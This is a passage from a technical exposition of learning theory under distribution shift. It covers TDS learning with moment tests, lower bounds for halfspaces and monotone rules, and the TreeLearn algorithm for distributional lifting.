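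The validators must object no later than the expert would, although the learner doesn't know what the expert would do in the test environment. If K validators and one challenger come from the same distribution over the matching policies, then by symmetry the challenger is strictly the first to disagree with the acting policy with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The minimax theorem then gives a single distribution over validator sets that achieves this bound against every matching policy, including the expert's. The number of validators needed depends on the allowed error and $\delta$, not on the number of steps or the size of the policy class.

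For 1,000 policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 78,000 recordings of each kind are enough in theory to ensure that the policy stops in at most 5% of training runs and that its excess cost is at most 17.5% of the largest possible total cost. For a fixed maximum total cost, the number of recordings grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number can still depend on T indirectly, because a class with separate parameters for each step contains more policies.

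Randomised policies are harder because two of them can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these policies, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues prove that if the learner must choose a policy from the class, the number of labelled examples must grow at least as $1/\varepsilon^3$, even for one-step tasks. Their upper bound includes a term that grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$, and no efficient implementation of this version of SeqRejectron is known.

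### Testing the target first

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) lets the learner refuse the target as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it for a source whose inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a standard normal one. From labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, the learner either refuses or returns a classifier that labels every input. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

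- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if P = Q, the learner accepts.

Any PQ learner gives a TDS learner, which runs the PQ learner and refuses if the resulting classifier abstains on more than a small share of the target sample. If P = Q, the classifier rarely abstains, so the TDS learner rarely refuses. If the TDS learner doesn't refuse, the classifier abstains on few target points, and forcing it to answer on those adds few mistakes.

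Testing whether P and Q are equal generally takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features, but the learner only needs to check the properties of Q that affect its classifier. One test compares moments, which are averages of products of features. If some moment of degree up to 2k differs noticeably between source and target, the learner outputs no classifier. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p of degree k to the source labels by least squares and classifies by the sign of p.

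This works for classes in which every rule f, with labels coded as −1 and 1, lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on the source:

$$p_{\text{down}}(x) \le f(x) \le p_{\text{up}}(x), \qquad E_P\bigl[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\bigr] \le g$$

For any Q,

$$E_Q\bigl[(p-f)^2\bigr] \le 2E_Q\bigl[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2\bigr] + 2E_Q\bigl[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\bigr]$$

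Both terms on the right are averages of polynomials of degree 2k, so if the moments match, each has nearly the same value on the source as on the target. On the source, they are at most 8g and 2g, apart from sampling error. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, $(p-f)^2$ is at least 1, so the target error is at most about 10g, whatever the density ratio.

The number of moments grows quickly. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million of degree up to 4. The table gives running times for this and other methods with n features, where "noisy" means that the class may not contain a perfect classifier. The decision tree results assume uniformly distributed yes/no features, and the others assume a standard normal source.

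| Class | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | noisy | polynomial in n and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | exact | $n^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| All halfspaces | noisy | $n^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | noisy | $n^{\tilde O(k^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size s | noisy | $n^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the exponent for halfspaces at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is about 3 with exact labels and 400 with noisy labels.

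Halfspaces through the origin are easier because source data can locate the boundary precisely. Only inputs near the boundary remain in doubt, and with exact labels the learner can accept if few target inputs fall there. If the boundary's direction is uncertain by 0.01 radians, about 0.6% of a normal source is in doubt in two dimensions and about 8% in 100 dimensions, so the learner needs a more accurate direction in higher dimensions. A target whose inputs lie far from the boundary passes this test even if W is infinite.

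The method fails for a halfspace whose boundary is far from the origin, because the source examples may then all have the same label and give no information about the direction. Klivans and colleagues use moments in that case. Suppose 10,000 source examples are all negative. With 95% confidence, positives make up less than 0.03% of the source, so the boundary is at least 3.4 standard deviations from the origin. If the target's moments match those of the normal distribution up to degree 4, Markov's inequality implies that at most 2.2% of target inputs lie beyond that boundary, so the learner can safely label everything negative. Matching up to degree 6 lowers the limit to 0.9%.

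### Limits of testing

Some classes are much harder to learn with this kind of test than without a shift. A rule on yes/no features is monotone if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a positive label negative. When the $n$ features are uniformly distributed, known PAC learners take about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ time to learn monotone rules to a fixed accuracy, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for large $n$ and for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of at most 0.1, a TDS learner needs at least $2^{0.04n}$ source or target examples. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion examples. They prove the same bound for convex sets under a normal source.

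*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies how much computation it takes to learn halfspaces. Its lower bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which use data only through averages of chosen quantities. These include many standard methods, but not the parity learner above, which solves linear equations. All these results assume a normal source and exact labels. "Balanced" means that each label makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the source.

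| Class | Source labels | Cost of statistical-query learning |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace through the origin | any | polynomial |
| One general halfspace | any | about $n^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Two or more halfspaces through the origin | any | power of n that grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks |
| Fixed number of halfspaces through the origin | balanced | polynomial |
| Two general halfspaces | balanced | at least about $n^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ |

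The bound for one general halfspace comes from a target distribution that differs from the source only in one hidden direction. Along that direction, the target matches the low moments of a normal distribution but has a noticeable share of inputs far from the center. If a distant boundary cuts off those inputs, nearly all the source labels are the same, so they don't reveal where the boundary is. To be safe, the learner has to detect the hidden direction, which takes a statistical-query algorithm a great deal of work.

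The lower bounds for general halfspaces hold only when the number of features n is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. With 100 features, this requires $\varepsilon$ to be of order 10⁻⁸ or smaller, so the bounds do not rule out a fast test at ordinary accuracies.

For balanced intersections of k halfspaces through the origin, the same paper gives faster algorithms than the moment test. The learner uses source data to find a low-dimensional space that nearly contains the normal vectors of all k halfspaces. It covers that space with a fine grid of directions, forms every intersection of k halfspaces from the grid, and keeps those with low source error. If the remaining intersections agree with each other on nearly all target inputs, it returns any one of them. One version takes time polynomial in n times an exponential in a power of $k/\varepsilon$, whereas the moment test has $k/\varepsilon$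 in the exponent of n.

No test on unlabelled inputs can detect a change in the labelling rule. Let λ be the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If P = Q but every target label is the opposite of the source label, then λ = 1. The learner must still accept to satisfy completeness, because without target labels its data are the same as if nothing had changed. An error proportional to λ is therefore unavoidable. The general guarantee for the moment test bounds the target error by $32\lambda + \varepsilon$, which allows an error of more than 32% when λ is only 1%.

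### Accepting small shifts

Completeness applies only to targets identical to the source, so a TDS learner may reject a target with a harmless shift. But if the total variation distance between source and target is $t$, any such learner that uses $u$ target inputs accepts with probability at least $1-\delta-ut$. With 10,000 inputs and a distance of one in a million, the shift lowers the acceptance probability by at most one percentage point.

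Some tests allow much larger shifts. Klivans and colleagues' learner for halfspaces through the origin can accept any target that is log-concave with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal and uniform distributions. For example, the source could be normal and the target uniform on a suitably scaled cube, in which case W would be finite but could be very large in high dimensions.

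A learner can also tolerate more distribution shift by allowing a larger error. It uses a PQ classifier and accepts the target if the classifier abstains on at most a share θ of it. Ignoring sampling error, the error on an accepted target is at most $\varepsilon + \theta$. The learner accepts every target within total variation distance $\theta - \varepsilon$ of the source, and every target with a ratio bound W of at most $\theta/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the error is at most 11%, and the learner accepts all targets with a distance of at most 0.09 or with W at most 10. It may also accept other targets, and it doesn't need to know W. The difficulty is the running time of PQ learning.

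### Splitting the target into simple pieces

Labelled target examples remove the problem of transfer, but learning from them can still be computationally hard. Many efficient learners, including those for DNF formulas, work only when the inputs follow a simple distribution. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such a learner on a more complicated distribution Q, a technique called distributional lifting.

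The complexity of Q can be measured by the depth of a decision tree. A tree of depth d uses up to d yes/no questions about an input's features to sort it into one of at most $2^d$ leaves. (Here d is the depth of the tree, not the VC dimension.) Q has depth d if some tree of that depth splits the inputs so that those in each leaf follow a distribution the simple learner can handle. For example, the features of messages in a mailbox might be strongly related overall but independent once we know whether a message is private and whether it has an attachment. The mailbox would then have depth 2 for a learner that requires independent features.

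If the pieces are uniform, no input is more than $2^d$ times as likely under Q as under the uniform distribution. This bound does not help, because the learner has no labelled examples from the uniform distribution. Transferring from Q to the uniform distribution requires a bound on the inverse ratio, which may be infinite.

The algorithm, TreeLearn, does not know the tree:

1. Draw a labelled training sample and a separate labelled test sample from Q.
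2. For each choice of d features and each combination of values for them, run the simple learner on the training examples with those values. Save the resulting classifier.
3. Find the tree of depth d that makes the fewest mistakes on the test sample when each leaf uses its saved classifier.
4. Return that tree with its classifiers.

With 100 features and d = 3, step 2 trains about 1.3 million classifiers. There are up to 100⁸ trees, too many to try individually, but step 3 can build the best one recursively. For each possible first question, it finds the best smaller tree on each side, then keeps the question with the fewest total mistakes. This takes about 8 million recursive calls.

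The correct tree is one of the candidates, and the simple learner works in each of its leaves that receives enough data. But TreeLearn may return a quite different tree, whose leaves may not be simple. The simple learner's guarantee does not apply in leaves that aren't simple, so a classifier could fit the training examples there but fail on new ones. TreeLearn therefore compares the trees on the separate test sample and picks the best one, which must do at least as well on that sample as the correct tree.

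If the simple learner needs m examples to reach an expected error of $\varepsilon$, TreeLearn reaches an expected error of at most $4\varepsilon$ with a number of examples of order

$$\frac{2^d m}{\varepsilon} + \frac{2^d \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is for training. Leaves with probability below $\varepsilon/2^d$ can be ignored because together they have total probability at most $\varepsilon$ under Q. Every other leaf needs about m examples. The second term is for testing. There are at most $n^{2^d}$ trees, and the logarithm of that number is $2^d \ln n$.

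Suppose the simple learner needs 1,000 examples to reach an error of 1.25%. For d = 3 and 100 features, the constants in the proof give about 1.3 million training examples and 120,000 test examples for a final error of 5%. The running time grows as $n^{O(d)}$, so the method is practical only for shallow trees. At d = 10, step 3 alone would take about 10²³ calls.

TreeLearn also preserves tolerance to noise. If the simple learner's error rises by at most c times the share of corrupted data, TreeLearn's error rises by at most (2c + 2) times that share.

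An earlier method, from 2023, first learned the tree and then trained a classifier in each leaf. To learn the tree, it had to request inputs from any subset it chose, which random examples do not allow. Blanc and colleagues prove that no feasible number of random examples can replace those requests. Let Q be uniform over a random half of all $2^n$ inputs. With high probability, that half includes between a third and two thirds of the inputs in every leaf of every tree of depth up to $n - O(\log n)$, so no such tree splits Q into nearly uniform pieces. But until some input appears twice, a sample from Q is indistinguishable from a sample from the uniform distribution, for which a tree of depth 0 is enough.

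Repeats become likely only after about $2^{n/2}$ examples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. The same random halves make the density ratio hard to estimate in Ben-David and Urner's lower bound. TreeLearn avoids this difficulty because it only has to find which tree gives accurate classifiers and doesn't have to estimate Q.

Blanc and colleagues extend the method to pieces that do not form a tree. Each piece still fixes the values of at most d features, but the pieces need only be disjoint and cover all the inputs that Q produces. Some distributions split into about n such pieces with d of order log n, although a tree would need a depth close to n. The learner builds an ordered list of pieces and labels each input with the classifier of the first piece that contains it. At each step, among the pieces that cover a large enough share of the remaining test examples, the learner adds the one whose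 classifier has the lowest error rate on the examples it covers. With s pieces, the number of examples needed grows with s instead of $2^d$, apart from a factor of d and logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$.
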